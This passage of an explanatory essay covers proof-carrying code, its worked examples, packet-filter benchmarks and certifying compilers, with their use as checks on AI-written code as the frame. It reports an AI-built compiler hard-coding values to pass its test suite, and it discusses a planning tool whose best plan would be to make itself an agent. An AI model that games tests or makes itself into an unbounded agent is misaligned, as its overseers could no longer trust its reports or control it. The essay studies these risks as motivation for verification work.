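# Proof-carrying code and AI code generators: what a machine-checked proof can and cannot establish about a generated program

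## Why ask an AI to prove things about the code it writes

Proof-carrying code is a method for deciding whether to run a program from an untrusted source. The supplier sends the program with a formal proof that the program has some stated property. The proof is a computer file detailed enough for a machine to confirm every step. The recipient checks the proof with a small checking program and runs the supplied program only if the proof passes. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed the method for small pieces of code that users wanted to install inside an operating system. Thirty years later, the untrusted source is often an AI system, which may produce more code than anyone will read, or a short program too subtle for its reader to follow.

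Companies already face a mild form of this. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) carried the company's label for AI authorship. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The proportion of changes that reversed earlier ones declined slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they add that such counts miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems. This was one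 company with unlimited tool budgets, but open-source projects look similar. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of the merged pull requests that people wrote together with AI had received no review or comment from anyone else.

### What a recipient can do

The easiest option is to trust the source. A digital signature establishes who sent a program, but as Necula and Lee point out, anyone can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, an essay by a former doctoral student of Necula's, recalls the event-stream incident, in which a new maintainer took over a popular JavaScript package and hid a vulnerability in it that became active only in certain circumstances involving bitcoin. Checking the package's origin would not have helped, because it came from its maintainer.

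Testing shows that a program behaves correctly on the inputs somebody tried. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, a language for writing both programs and machine-checked proofs, describes a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic built with parallel AI agents in two weeks for under $20,000. The compiler worked on several large real programs, but de Moura says it hard-coded values to satisfy its test suite and would not generalize. Better tests would probably have caught that, but he argues more broadly that a sufficiently adversarial producer can fit its program to any fixed set of tests.

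The recipient can also analyse the code by reading it or running an analysis tool over it, which can give assurance about simple properties. But for most interesting questions about what a program will do, no procedure gives the right answer for every program, so an analyser has to give up on some programs or get them wrong. The analyser also lacks the author's knowledge of why the code works.

Running a program in a sandbox, called confinement, limits the damage it can do without requiring anyone to understand it. Confinement can slow the program down. In 1996, the standard interpreted packet filters (small routines that pick out network traffic of interest) ran about ten times slower than Necula and Lee's proof-carrying ones. A sandbox also can't establish that a program's answers are right, and when it detects a violation, it can often only halt the program.

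A proof guarantees, before the program runs, that the stated property holds on every input, whoever wrote the code. It doesn't cover properties that nobody stated, so people who work with proofs still use tests. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which reports on security software written by AI coding agents, treats the agent as an unreliable producer and puts proof first among four kinds of check. It keeps tests against independently written software because only those tests exercised how the program communicates with other programs.

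### Producer, consumer, proof and checker

In Necula and Lee's terms, the code producer writes the program and its proof. The code consumer sets the required property, checks the proof and runs the program. A specification is a formal statement of what the program must or must not do. A proof checker is a program that confirms each step of a formal proof follows the rules of the logic.

*Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* compares proof-carrying code to house-building. A contracting firm delivers each house with blueprints and a document that lets an expert quickly confirm the house is sound, so the buyer doesn't need to know or like the firm. The firm is the producer, the buyer is the consumer, the building regulations are the specification, the document is the proof, and the expert is the checker.

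Necula and Lee give an example short enough to print here. An operating system keeps a table in which each user process has an entry of two memory words: a tag, and a data word eight bytes after it. A process may install its own code to work on its entry. The specification, roughly, lets that code read both words, lets it write the data word only if the tag is not zero, and forbids access to the rest of the table. The program below adds one to the data word if the tag is not zero. Registers r0, r1 and r2 are storage cells in the processor, and r0 initially holds the address of the tag.

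```
1  r1 := r0 + 8            address of the data word
2  r0 := memory[r0 + 8]    fetch the data word
3  r2 := memory[r1 - 8]    fetch the tag
4  r0 := r0 + 1            add one
5  if r2 = 0 go to 7       tag is zero: skip the write
6  memory[r1] := r0        write the data word back
7  return
```

The program is safe, though a careful reader might distrust two of its steps. Line 2 overwrites the register that held the tag's address, but line 3 recovers the address as (r0 + 8) − 8, where r0 is the register's original value. Line 4 changes the data before line 5 has tested the tag, but it changes only the processor's copy. A formal proof has to justify even the subtraction in line 3, because machine arithmetic wraps around at 2⁶⁴ and (r0 + 8) − 8 = r0 holds only if r0 began as a valid 64-bit value. The specification includes this as an assumption, so the proof can rely on it.

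### Finding a proof and checking one

Each step of a formal proof applies one rule from a fixed list. One rule, for example, allows a proof to state Q once it contains both P and "P implies Q". To check that step, a proof checker looks up the two earlier statements and compares symbols. It checks every other step the same way, then confirms that the last line is the statement the consumer asked for. None of this requires understanding why the program works. Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of C and validated the proof for the seven lines above in 1.4 milliseconds.

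Finding a proof means choosing which rules to apply to which facts, and in what order, and the number of possible sequences grows rapidly with their length. The problem is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm settles every case, so a search that has failed for a week may be a day from success or may be looking for a proof that doesn't exist. Loops are harder still because somebody has to think of an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass and is strong enough to imply the desired result. Necula and Lee describe their own proof-finding program as a toy. When it didn't get stuck, it produced proofs for packet filters in 5 to 10 seconds, and checking those proofs took 1 to 3 milliseconds. For a routine with a loop, they wrote the invariants by hand.

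Checking a proof is easy relative to the proof's length, but a proof can in principle be exponentially larger than the program it concerns. Necula and Lee met no such case. They suggest this may be because they wrote their programs by hand, and people avoid the kind of tangled code that would lead to such large proofs. An AI code generator might not avoid it, so its proofs could be too long to check easily.

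The cost of finding proofs has largely determined who uses them for large programs. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) reports that seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, had 8,700 lines of C as of 2009, and that its proof ran to 200,000 lines and took 20 person-years. This works out to about half a day's work per line of C. For most software, he argues, bugs cost less than that much work.

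### The forecast that AI will make proof ordinary

Kleppmann predicts that language models will make formal verification, the practice of proving programs correct, mainstream. He gives three reasons. First, models are getting good at writing proofs, which will greatly reduce the work of producing them. Second, AI-written code creates a new need for proofs, since he would rather have the AI prove its code correct than have people review it. Third, the proof checker's precision makes up for the model's unreliability, because the checker rejects any nonsense the model invents and the model tries again. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes this as "Trust is free", meaning that the only open question is whether the model can find a proof.

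In December 2025, Kleppmann conceded that a human specialist still had to guide the work. Within months, others reported that some projects needed little guidance. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes an AI agent that developed a correctness proof for part of a compiler while humans gave high-level direction and reviewed the result.

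De Moura points out that Heartbleed, a single bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed through two years of human code review, and that AI now produces code far faster than people ever did. He proposes letting AI write quickly but requiring it to prove its work to a checker of a few thousand lines, small enough for a person to audit completely. He wants the checker to come from someone other than the AI's vendor, which would have a conflict of interest. As an early sign that this can work, he cites an AI conversion of the compression library zlib, with a machine-checked theorem that decompression returns the original data. De Moura has an interest here, since the platform he describes is largely Lean, but the argument for a small independent checker doesn't depend on which one people choose.

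His claim that "a proof cannot be gamed" needs qualifying. If the checker is sound, a producer can't pass off a false statement as proved, but it can prove a true statement that is weaker than the one the consumer needed. Kleppmann acknowledges that once proofs are automatic, the hard part is the specification, because you have to know that the proved properties are the ones you cared about. He considers that progress, since a specification is far easier to write than a proof. De Moura adds that in some cases a slow program that is obviously correct can serve as the specification, and the AI can then write a fast version and prove the two equivalent.

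### A program with goals from a system without them

The shortcut works for compression, where people know what correct behaviour is. The demand from AI safety research is harder to define.

Some researchers hope to make powerful AI safe by building systems that pursue no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) describe a "Scientist AI" that only forms theories about the world and computes the probabilities of answers to questions. They allow that it might still acquire the properties of an agent, through deliberate modification or unintended behaviour. A follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), puts any agency a task requires into explicit code outside the predictor. People can audit this code, and the predictor controls it. The system's safety then depends partly on that code.

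A system without goals can write a program that pursues one. If someone asks for a program that keeps a warehouse stocked at the lowest cost, the best answer could well be one that makes plans, monitors the results and revises its plans. This could also happen without a request for such a program. A code generator that tries many candidates and keeps the highest scorer may keep one that plans, because planning scores well.

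*Tools want to become agents*, an essay on an internet forum, goes further. It argues that if someone asks a powerful planning tool for the best way to reach almost any goal, the best plan will be to turn the AI itself into an agent with that goal, because the AI is the most capable resource available. Commenters objected that a tool with a finite task and an instruction to stop has no reason to create something that doesn't stop, just as a map service asked for directions to one town doesn't send the driver to another. The reply was that stopping after proposing a plan doesn't limit what the plan contains. That seems right, but it shows only that such a plan could rank first. How often one would depends on how a particular tool ranks plans, and the essay doesn't specify a tool.

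Even a modest chance that a generated program contains an optimizer would give the consumer a reason to ask for more than the usual guarantees. The consumer can forbid particular acts, such as opening a network connection or writing outside one directory, but a program that searches for whatever raises its score may find a harmful route that nobody has forbidden. The consumer might therefore want a single certificate that the program contains no optimizer.

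"Optimizer" here provisionally means a system that searches among options for those that score high on some objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives two examples: planning algorithms, which search through possible plans, and learning algorithms, which search through possible settings of a model. In programming, the word has an older meaning, the part of a compiler that rewrites code to run faster or take less space. A program processed by a compiler's optimizer doesn't necessarily contain an optimizer in the first sense, which is the one that worries safety researchers.

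Even if someone could issue the certificate, it would rule out useful programs such as route planners, which are optimizers by this definition because they search through routes for a short one. There is also a difficulty in principle, because Hubinger and colleagues hold that being an optimizer depends on a system's internal structure and not on its input-output behaviour, whereas the guarantee for the seven-line program above concerned only what it did to memory. Three questions remain: which properties of a program anyone can state precisely enough to prove, whether the absence of an optimizer is one of them, and what a program may still do after its proof has passed.

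## How proof-carrying code works

In Necula and Lee's scheme, proving a program safe means proving one logical formula. The code consumer publishes a procedure for computing that formula from a program's instructions. The code producer runs the procedure on its program, proves the resulting formula, and sends the program and the proof together. The consumer then runs the same procedure on the program it received and checks that the proof establishes the resulting formula. As Felty points out in *An Introduction to Proof-Carrying Code* (2002), recomputing the formula ensures that the proof is about the code that will run. Otherwise, a producer could attach a proof about a harmless program to a harmful one.

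### The safety policy

A safety policy is the specification a consumer publishes, together with the rules a producer may use to prove compliance. Necula and Lee's policy has three parts. The first is a verification-condition generator, the procedure that turns a program into a formula. The second is the set of axioms and inference rules allowed in a proof, here ordinary logic plus facts about 64-bit arithmetic. The third is a precondition, which states what the consumer guarantees will be true whenever it starts the program.

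The seven-line program from the previous section adds one to a process's data word if the tag beside it isn't zero. The operating system starts the program with the address of the tag in register r0, and its precondition is:

```
Pre  =  r0 mod 2^64 = r0
        ∧ readable(r0)
        ∧ readable(r0 ⊕ 8)
        ∧ (sel(m, r0) ≠ 0  ⇒  writable(r0 ⊕ 8))
```

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". The circled plus is the processor's wrap-around addition, and sel(m, a) is the word stored at address a in memory m. The first clause is the assumption that r0 holds a valid 64-bit value, and the other three are the access rules already described, written in symbols. No other address appears in the precondition, so a producer has no premise for proving that any other access is allowed. The policy therefore protects the rest of the table without listing its contents.

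A policy can also include a postcondition, a statement that must be true when the program returns. The table example doesn't need one, so its postcondition is "true". Necula and Lee suggest a variant in which the tag is a lock. The program would have to acquire the lock before writing, and the postcondition would require it to release the lock before returning.

The consumer checks a proof once and can then run the program any number of times, but Felty notes that the precondition has to hold on every run. In the table example, the operating system ensures this by always putting the address of the calling process's own entry in r0.

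### A machine that halts on unsafe accesses

Proving that a program is safe requires an exact definition of "safe." Necula and Lee define it with an abstract machine, a mathematical description of how a processor executes instructions. Their machine behaves like the DEC Alpha, the processor they used, except that it checks every memory access. If a program tries to read an unreadable address or write to an unwritable one, the machine has no rule for continuing, so execution stops. A program is safe if it never stops this way.

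The table below gives the rule for each kind of instruction, where x and y are registers. The last column contains VC(i), the verification condition for line i, a formula that must be true just before that line executes for the rest of the run to be safe. The expression upd(m, a, v) is memory m after storing v at address a.

| Instruction at line i | Step of the abstract machine | VC(i) |
|---|---|---|
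| x := y + c | put y ⊕ c in x, go to line i+1 | VC(i+1), with y ⊕ c in place of x |
| x := memory[y + n] | if readable(y ⊕ n), put that word in x, go to line i+1 | readable(y ⊕ n) ∧ VC(i+1), with sel(m, y ⊕ n) in place of x |
| memory[x + n] := y | if writable(x ⊕ n), store y there, go to line i+1 | writable(x ⊕ n) ∧ VC(i+1), with upd(m, x ⊕ n, y) in place of m |
| if x = 0 go to j | go to line j if x is 0, otherwise to line i+1 | (x = 0 ⇒ VC(j)) ∧ (x ≠ 0 ⇒ VC(i+1)) |
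| return | end normally | the postcondition |

The generator works from the last line of the program to the first, because each line's condition depends on the condition for a later line. For example, if x must be less than 10 after the instruction x := y + 1, then y + 1 must be less than 10 before it. The generator produces the earlier condition by text substitution, replacing x with y + 1 in the later one, without running the code or inferring its purpose.

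A real Alpha processor performs none of these checks, but if a proof establishes that they would all succeed, the program behaves the same on the processor as on the abstract machine. The abstract machine omits caches, timing and interrupts, so the guarantee doesn't cover anything that depends on them. Necula and Lee left them out because a complete model of the processor would have been complex and hard to trust.

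### The safety predicate and the safety theorem

The formula that the producer has to prove is the safety predicate. For a program Π it is:

```
SP(Π, Pre, Post)  =  ∀ r0 … r10, m.  Pre ⇒ VC(1)
```

In words, whatever the eleven registers and memory contain, if the precondition holds, the verification condition for the first line also holds. The instruction set lets a program name only these eleven registers, so the program can't change the ones the operating system reserves.

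The safety theorem connects this formula to the abstract machine. Let ρ be the contents of the registers and memory at some moment, and write ⊢ P when the policy's rules suffice to prove P:

```
If      ⊢ SP(Π, Pre, Post),
        ρ₀ satisfies Pre,
        and the machine can get from (ρ₀, line 1) to (ρ, line i),
then    either line i is "return" and ρ satisfies Post,
        or the machine can take another step from (ρ, line i).
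```

A certified program thus never gets stuck on any input that meets the precondition. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) gives a proof for a closely related machine. The verification condition for a load requires that the address be readable and that the next line's condition hold with the loaded value filled in. If the load's condition is true, the machine can therefore take the step, and the next line's condition is true afterward. Similar reasoning works for every other instruction. The condition for line 1 is true at the start, so by induction the current line's condition stays true for the whole run.

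The theorem assumes that the policy's axioms are true. If one were false, a producer might use it to prove an unsafe program safe.

### The seven-line program, worked backwards

Applying the rules to the example from the bottom up gives the following conditions. The symbol ⊖ is subtraction that wraps around in the same way as ⊕.

| Line | Instruction | Condition just before the line |
|---|---|---|
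| 7 | return | true |
| 6 | memory[r1] := r0 | writable(r1) |
| 5 | if r2 = 0 go to 7 | r2 ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r1) |
| 4 | r0 := r0 + 1 | r2 ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r1) |
| 3 | r2 := memory[r1 − 8] | readable(r1 ⊖ 8) ∧ (sel(m, r1 ⊖ 8) ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r1)) |
| 2 | r0 := memory[r0 + 8] | readable(r0 ⊕ 8) ∧ readable(r1 ⊖ 8) ∧ (sel(m, r1 ⊖ 8) ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r1)) |
| 1 | r1 := r0 + 8 | readable(r0 ⊕ 8) ∧ readable(r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8) ∧ (sel(m, r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8) ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r0 ⊕ 8)) |

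Line 4 changes r0, but the condition below it doesn't contain r0, so the condition stays the same. Line 3 puts the tag in r2, so the tag's memory location replaces r2 in the formula. By line 1, every register in the formula refers to its value at the start. The formula no longer shows that the program reused r0 or incremented the data before testing the tag, either of which might worry a human reader.

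The producer now has to derive the line 1 condition from the precondition. That the data word is readable is already one of the precondition's clauses. For the tag, the precondition has readable(r0), whereas the program needs readable(r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8). This is the key step, and it uses an arithmetic rule of the policy:

```
if  e mod 2^64 = e   then   e ⊕ c ⊖ c = e
```

The precondition's first clause supplies the premise for e = r0, so r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8 equals r0 and the tag is readable. For the write, the proof temporarily assumes that the word at r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8 isn't zero. By the same equation, the word at r0 isn't zero, so the precondition's last clause gives writable(r0 ⊕ 8). This proves the implication. Necula and Lee's theorem prover found this proof without help.

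### What happens if someone changes the program

Suppose an attacker intercepts the program and changes line 6 to write to memory[r1 + 8], which holds the tag of the next process's entry. The safety predicate that the consumer recomputes now contains writable(r0 ⊕ 8 ⊕ 8). The attached proof establishes writable(r0 ⊕ 8), so the formulas don't match and the check fails. The attacker can't repair the proof either. The precondition allows a state in which the tag isn't zero and the program may not write to the next entry, so the new predicate is false and can't be proved with sound rules.

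If the attacker instead changes line 4 to add two, the check passes. The number added in line 4 does not appear in the safety predicate, so the predicate is unchanged and the old proof still proves it. One proof can therefore certify many programs. The altered program corrupts the data word, but it accesses only permitted addresses, which is all the policy required. Felty describes such code as still safe, though it may not do what it was intended to do.

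The consumer also rejects an altered proof if it contains an invalid step or proves the wrong formula. If the alteration happens to produce a different valid proof of the right formula, the new proof is as good as the original. An attacker can even replace both the program and the proof, as long as the new pair passes the check. Necula and Lee call proof-carrying code tamper-proof in the sense that it protects the consumer from unsafe code. It doesn't ensure that the program does what the producer intended, and it gives the consumer no evidence of who wrote the program.

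### Loops and invariants

The backward calculation works for the seven-line program because its only jump goes forward. In a loop, the condition for the first line depends on the condition for the last line, which in turn depends on the condition for the first. Necula's 1997 paper shows how to resolve this circular dependency, using a routine that adds up a list as its example.

The routine is an assembly-language extension to a program in ML, a language whose compiler prevents programs from confusing numbers with memory addresses. Hand-written assembly code normally forfeits that protection. Necula's safety policy restores it with typing rules that describe how the ML compiler lays out data in memory. The number 0 represents an empty list. Any other list is the address of a cell with two words, one for the first element and one for the rest of the list. Each element is either an integer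 or a pair of integers. Simplified, the routine is:

```
     r1 := 0                          running total
L:   INVARIANT: r0 is a list and r1 is an integer
     if r0 = 0 go to E                list is empty
     r2 := first word of cell r0      the element
     r0 := second word of cell r0     the rest of the list
     (if the element is a pair, add its two integers)
     r1 := r1 + r2
     go to L
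E:   r0 := r1
     return
```

The producer supplies the line marked INVARIANT. When the generator meets an invariant, it stops and uses the invariant as the condition for that line. The loop then falls apart into stretches of code without loops, and the generator treats each of them like the seven-line program. Writing Inv(i) for the invariant at line i, with the precondition counting as the invariant at the entry, the formula to prove is:

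```
∀ registers, m.   for every invariant line i:   Inv(i) ⇒ VC(i+1)
```

For the list routine, this produces two obligations. On entry, the producer has to prove that r0 is a list and 0 is an integer, which is immediate because r0 is a list by the precondition. For the loop, the producer may assume the invariant and has to prove that one pass makes only allowed reads and leaves the invariant true. The test at the top of the loop checks whether r0 is zero. If r0 is a list and isn't zero, a typing rule establishes that both words of its cell are readable and that the second word is a list. The new total is an integer because it is a sum of integers. If r0 is zero, the routine returns r1, which is an integer by the invariant, as the postcondition requires.

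Necula's later textbook chapter, also titled *Proof-Carrying Code*, compares this to proof by induction, where one assumes a statement for one case and proves it for the next. The comparison explains why the consumer can safely use invariants from an untrusted producer. Every invariant appears in the formula both as an assumption and as something to prove, so an invariant that is false or too weak prevents the producer from completing the proof but does not harm the consumer. If the producer claimed that r0 is never zero, the entry obligation would fail, because the list may be empty. If it claimed only that r1 is an integer, the entry obligation would hold, but the producer could not prove that the reads in the loop are safe.

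The consumer learns little about this routine. The postcondition requires only that the result be an integer, so a routine that always returned 0 would satisfy it. The theorem for programs with loops guarantees that every read is allowed whether or not the program terminates, but it guarantees the postcondition only if the program terminates. A routine that looped forever without accessing memory would therefore also pass. Both gaps come from the policy Necula chose. The verification-condition method can handle stronger statements about results, but somebody would have to write them and the producer would have to prove them.

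### Checking a proof as type checking

Necula and Lee used the Edinburgh Logical Framework (LF), a small language for describing logics, to represent and check proofs. In LF, checking a proof becomes type checking, the test a compiler uses to confirm, for example, that a function expecting a number receives one, not text.

The idea is to treat "proof of P" as a type, with a different type for each formula P. An inference rule is then a function that takes proofs and returns a proof. In simplified notation, three of the rules are:

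```
and_intro  :  proof of P  →  proof of R  →  proof of (P ∧ R)
imp_elim   :  proof of (P ⇒ R)  →  proof of P  →  proof of R
imp_intro  :  (proof of P → proof of R)  →  proof of (P ⇒ R)
```

The rule and_intro takes a proof of P and a proof of R and returns a proof of "P and R". The rule imp_elim takes a proof of "P implies R" and a proof of P and returns a proof of R. The rule imp_intro proves "P implies R" from a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of R. The function's argument serves as a temporary assumption. A variable has no meaning outside its function, so the type checker catches any proof that uses the assumption there.

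The proof that the seven-line program may write the data word takes this form:

```
imp_intro ( u ↦ imp_elim  h  (rewrite u) )
```

Here u is the assumption that the word at r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8 isn't zero, and "rewrite" stands for the steps that replace r0 ⊕ 8 ⊖ 8 with r0. The symbol h is the precondition's last clause, that a nonzero tag makes the data word writable. The checker works out the type of the whole expression from the types of its parts and compares it with the type the consumer requires. If a producer replaced h with the clause readable(r0), imp_elim would no longer receive a proof of an implication, and the checker would reject the expression as a compiler rejects a badly typed function call.

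Necula proves that this encoding is adequate, meaning that properly formed LF expressions of type "proof of P" correspond one to one with derivations of P. Any expression that passes the type check therefore represents a real derivation. Type checking in full LF can take exponential time in the worst case, so he also defines a restricted version that avoids the slow part and can still express these logics.

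The checker reads the safety policy's list of rules as data, so the consumer can switch policies by replacing the list and keeping the checker. Necula used the same checker for the ML routine and for packet filters. This reuse makes the checker easier to trust, since a program used for many purposes gets more scrutiny than one written for a single policy.

The trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for a passed check to be reliable. It includes the checker, the verification-condition generator and the axioms. Among the axioms are arithmetic rules that Necula says he chose "a bit haphazardly" and extended as needed. Later work reduced what the consumer must trust. Klein and Nanz, with colleagues, proved a generic verification-condition generator sound in Isabelle/HOL, a system for writing machine-checked proofs. A variant called foundational proof-carrying code minimizes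 the size of the consumer's verifier by requiring far more detailed proofs from the producer.

### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters. An operating system runs these filters on every packet that arrives, so speed matters. A faulty filter is dangerous because it runs inside the system's own memory.

The policy followed that of the BSD Packet Filter, the standard system at the time. A filter could read only the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. It could jump only forward, which guarantees that it terminates. The precondition was that packets are at least 64 bytes long, the minimum on an Ethernet network, and that the packet and the scratch area don't overlap. Because they don't overlap, a proof can rely on the packet staying unchanged when the filter writes to the scratch area.

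They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language and measured them on a 175 MHz DEC Alpha workstation:

| Filter | Packets it accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Time to check proof (ms) | Memory to check proof (KB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 | 5.5 |
| 2 | IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 | 8.7 |
| 3 | IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 | 24.6 |
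| 4 | TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 | 15.1 |

For these filters, the proof was about three times as large as the code. Checking time grew more slowly than program length. Filter 3 has nearly six times as many instructions as filter 1 but took three times as long to check. Four programs of at most 47 instructions are weak evidence of how checking time would grow for large programs.

Hand-tuning didn't prevent the proofs. To find the port number, filter 4 needs four times the value of a small field in the packet. The obvious code shifts a 64-bit word, masks it twice and multiplies by four. Necula and Lee reduced this to one shift and one mask, and their system still produced a proof.

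They compared the filters with three alternatives on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy network at Carnegie Mellon University. The BSD system interprets each filter and checks every access as it happens, which made it ten times slower than the proof-carrying filters. Versions written in the safe part of the programming language Modula-3, which rules out invalid memory accesses, took about twice as long. The proof-carrying filters also ran about 25% faster than filters using software fault isolation, a technique that inserts checks into the machine code.

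These figures measure somewhat different things. The proof-carrying filters were hand-written assembly code and the Modula-3 ones came from a compiler, so part of the twofold gap is due to the compiler, and Necula and Lee acknowledge that a newer one might have done better. Another part is due to bounds checks, many of which the Modula-3 compiler kept because the language's types couldn't express that every packet has at least 64 bytes. The precondition for the proof-carrying filters includes this fact as a single clause. For software fault isolation, Necula and Lee inserted checks into the same assembly code, so the 25% is the best estimate of the overhead of the checks alone. Even this comparison is inexact, because the fault-isolated filters followed a looser policy that let them read a whole 2,048-byte block around the packet.

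Checking the proof takes time at the start, so a filter saves time overall only after it has processed enough packets. Filter 4 reached that point after 1,200 packets compared with the BSD system, 10,500 compared with Modula-3 and 28,000 compared with software fault isolation. At the network's rate of about 1,000 packets per second, the longest of these periods is about half a minute. A program that runs once and exits might never make up the time spent on the check, though the check might still be worth having for safety.

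### Where the proofs come from

The experiment made the consumer's side look nearly solved, but Necula and Lee write that "the main practical difficulty" lies in generating the proofs, which is the producer's job. Even for their packet filters, which had no loops, the theorem prover sometimes got stuck until a programmer added elementary facts, such as that a number greater than zero is also at least zero.

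Only one routine, which computes the checksum of an internet packet's header, has a loop. It is 39 instructions long, and they wrote its loop invariants by hand. It ran twice as fast as the operating system's standard C version, and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check. They call invariants the main obstacle to automatic proof for general assembly-language programs.

The invariant for the list routine was easier to find because the policy concerned only types. For such a policy, the invariant usually just records the type of each register in use, and Necula could find it with simple rules. No comparable rules exist for statements about what a program computes.

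A producer who can't prove a program safe can change the program, an option that ordinary program verification lacks. If it is hard to prove that an array access stays within bounds, the producer can insert a test just before the access, which makes the proof easy by supplying the missing fact. The program runs a little slower, but the consumer's guarantee is the same. Necula and Lee never needed to do this for their examples.

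Even so, Necula doubted that proving finished machine code from scratch would scale to programs of realistic size. Compilation discards most of the information that would make a proof easy, such as the types in the source program. He thought it more promising to have the compiler produce the proof as it translates the program. The following year, he and Lee described such a system, Touchstone, in *The Design and Implementation of a Certifying Compiler*.

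## Carrying a guarantee through the compiler

Necula and Lee wrote their packet filters in assembly language, so their proofs were about the code that ran. Most programmers and most AI code generators write in a higher-level language such as C and use a compiler to produce the machine code. A proof about the C code doesn't automatically cover that machine code. If the compiler mistranslates a comparison, the program that runs will be wrong even though the proof is valid.

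There are three established ways to close this gap. Write S for the source program, C for the compiled program and P for the property the consumer wants. Each method has its own theorem:

```
Certifying compiler      if Check(C, proof) accepts,
                         then C has property P

Translation validation   if Validate(S, C) accepts,
                         then every behaviour of C is a behaviour of S

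Verified compiler        for every S:  if Compile(S) = C,
                         then every behaviour of C is a behaviour of S
```

A behaviour is what an outside observer could record of one run, namely its inputs and outputs and whether it ended. If every behaviour of S satisfies some requirement, the conclusion of the last two theorems implies that every behaviour of C does too. The certifying compiler's theorem establishes P for C directly, without reference to S, so nothing proved about S carries over to C.

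The program below, adapted from *Credible Compilation* (Rinard 1999), is small enough to take through all three. The rest of the system can read only the final value of g.

```
1  i := 0
2  x := 1
3  y := 2
4  if i ≥ 24 go to 7
5  i := i + x + y           compiler's version:  i := i + 3
6  g := 2 × i, then go to 4
7  exit
```

At line 5, x is always 1 and y is always 2, so the compiler replaces their sum with 3. Both versions finish with 48 in g. A faulty compiler that wrote i + 5 would produce a program that finishes with 50.

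### Certifying compilers: Touchstone and typed assembly language

Necula and Lee's Touchstone translates a type-safe subset of C into assembly language for the DEC Alpha. For each function, it also emits the argument and result types and a type invariant for each loop. A separate program, the certifier, computes a verification condition from the assembly code, much as in the packet-filter system. The certifier then either produces a proof of type and memory safety or points to a possible violation.

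For line 5, the certifier has to prove that i + 3 is an integer if i is. It could prove the same of i + 5, so the faulty program would pass. Necula and Lee accepted this limitation to keep the check simple, since comparing the whole compiled program with its source is much harder.

The certificate is more useful where the compiler has removed a safety check. Their example adds up an array of a1 integers that starts at address a0, with register t0 as the index. Touchstone's source language requires a bounds check on every array access, but the optimizing compiler deletes this one as unnecessary. The loop invariant includes t0 ≥ 0, and the loop ends when t0 reaches a1, so the certifier has to prove:

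```
a0 is an array of a1 integers  ∧  t0 ≥ 0  ∧  t0 < a1
      ⇒  reading address a0 + 4 × t0 is safe
```

This follows from the definition of an array. If the compiler had deleted the check in a loop that ran one element too far, the certifier would have had only t0 ≤ a1 to work with, and the proof would have failed.

On many programs, Touchstone's code ran as fast as code from two standard C compilers, or within 15% of it. Necula and Lee report, without giving a count, that the "vast majority" of their compiler's bugs produced unsafe code on at least one test program, and that the certifier caught it. The prototype did not support floating-point numbers, recursive data structures or function pointers, and they expected only function pointers to be difficult to add.

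Typed assembly language, which Greg Morrisett, David Walker and others developed in the late 1990s, replaces the separate proof with type declarations in the code. Each label has a type that lists what the registers must contain when execution reaches it. For the list-summing routine in the previous section, the type of the loop's label would be "r0 is a list and r1 is an integer". A type checker checks the code one block at a time and confirms that every jump to the label meets this requirement.

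To produce such code, a compiler has to keep type information through all its intermediate stages. Appel (2001) explains in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* that code that passes the type check at the lowest level is safe even if earlier stages of the compiler had bugs. The consumer still has to trust the typing rules, the type checker and the assembler that turns the checked text into machine code. Necula's textbook chapter treats Java bytecode verifiers as another form of the same idea, since they also rely on type declarations that come with the untrusted program.

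### Comparing the output with the source

Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman introduced translation validation in 1998. After each compilation, a validator compares the source program with the compiled one and tries to prove that the translation is correct. In the example, the validator would have to derive again that x + y is 3 at line 5, and it would then reject i + 5.

No algorithm can decide in every case whether two programs are equivalent, so validators use heuristics and sometimes reject good translations. If the compiler had written i + 4, the program would still finish with 48 in g, because 24 is a multiple of both 3 and 4. But i would take different values on the way, and a validator that requires i to match at line 6 would reject the program. The user would lose an optimization, but nothing would become unsafe. Namjoshi and Xue also point out, in *A Self-Certifying Compilation Framework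 for WebAssembly*, that the heuristics differ between kinds of transformation and that somebody has to verify each of them.

Rinard's answer, credible compilation, is to have the compiler explain its own work. With each transformation it produces two sets of claims. Standard invariants are facts about the original program, here that x = 1 and y = 2 just before lines 4, 5 and 6. Simulation invariants link the two programs, here by claiming that i and g have the same values in both whenever both reach the same line. The compiler also supplies a proof of these claims, by induction on the length of a run:

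- **Line 5 to line 6.** Assume i is the same in both programs before line 5. The original computes i + x + y, which equals i + 3 by the standard invariant. The new program computes i + 3, so i is still the same.
- **Arriving at line 4.** Execution comes either from line 3, where neither program has changed g, or from line 6, where both have set g to twice the same i.
- **Line 4 to line 7.** Since i is the same in both, both leave the loop at the same moment, with the same g.

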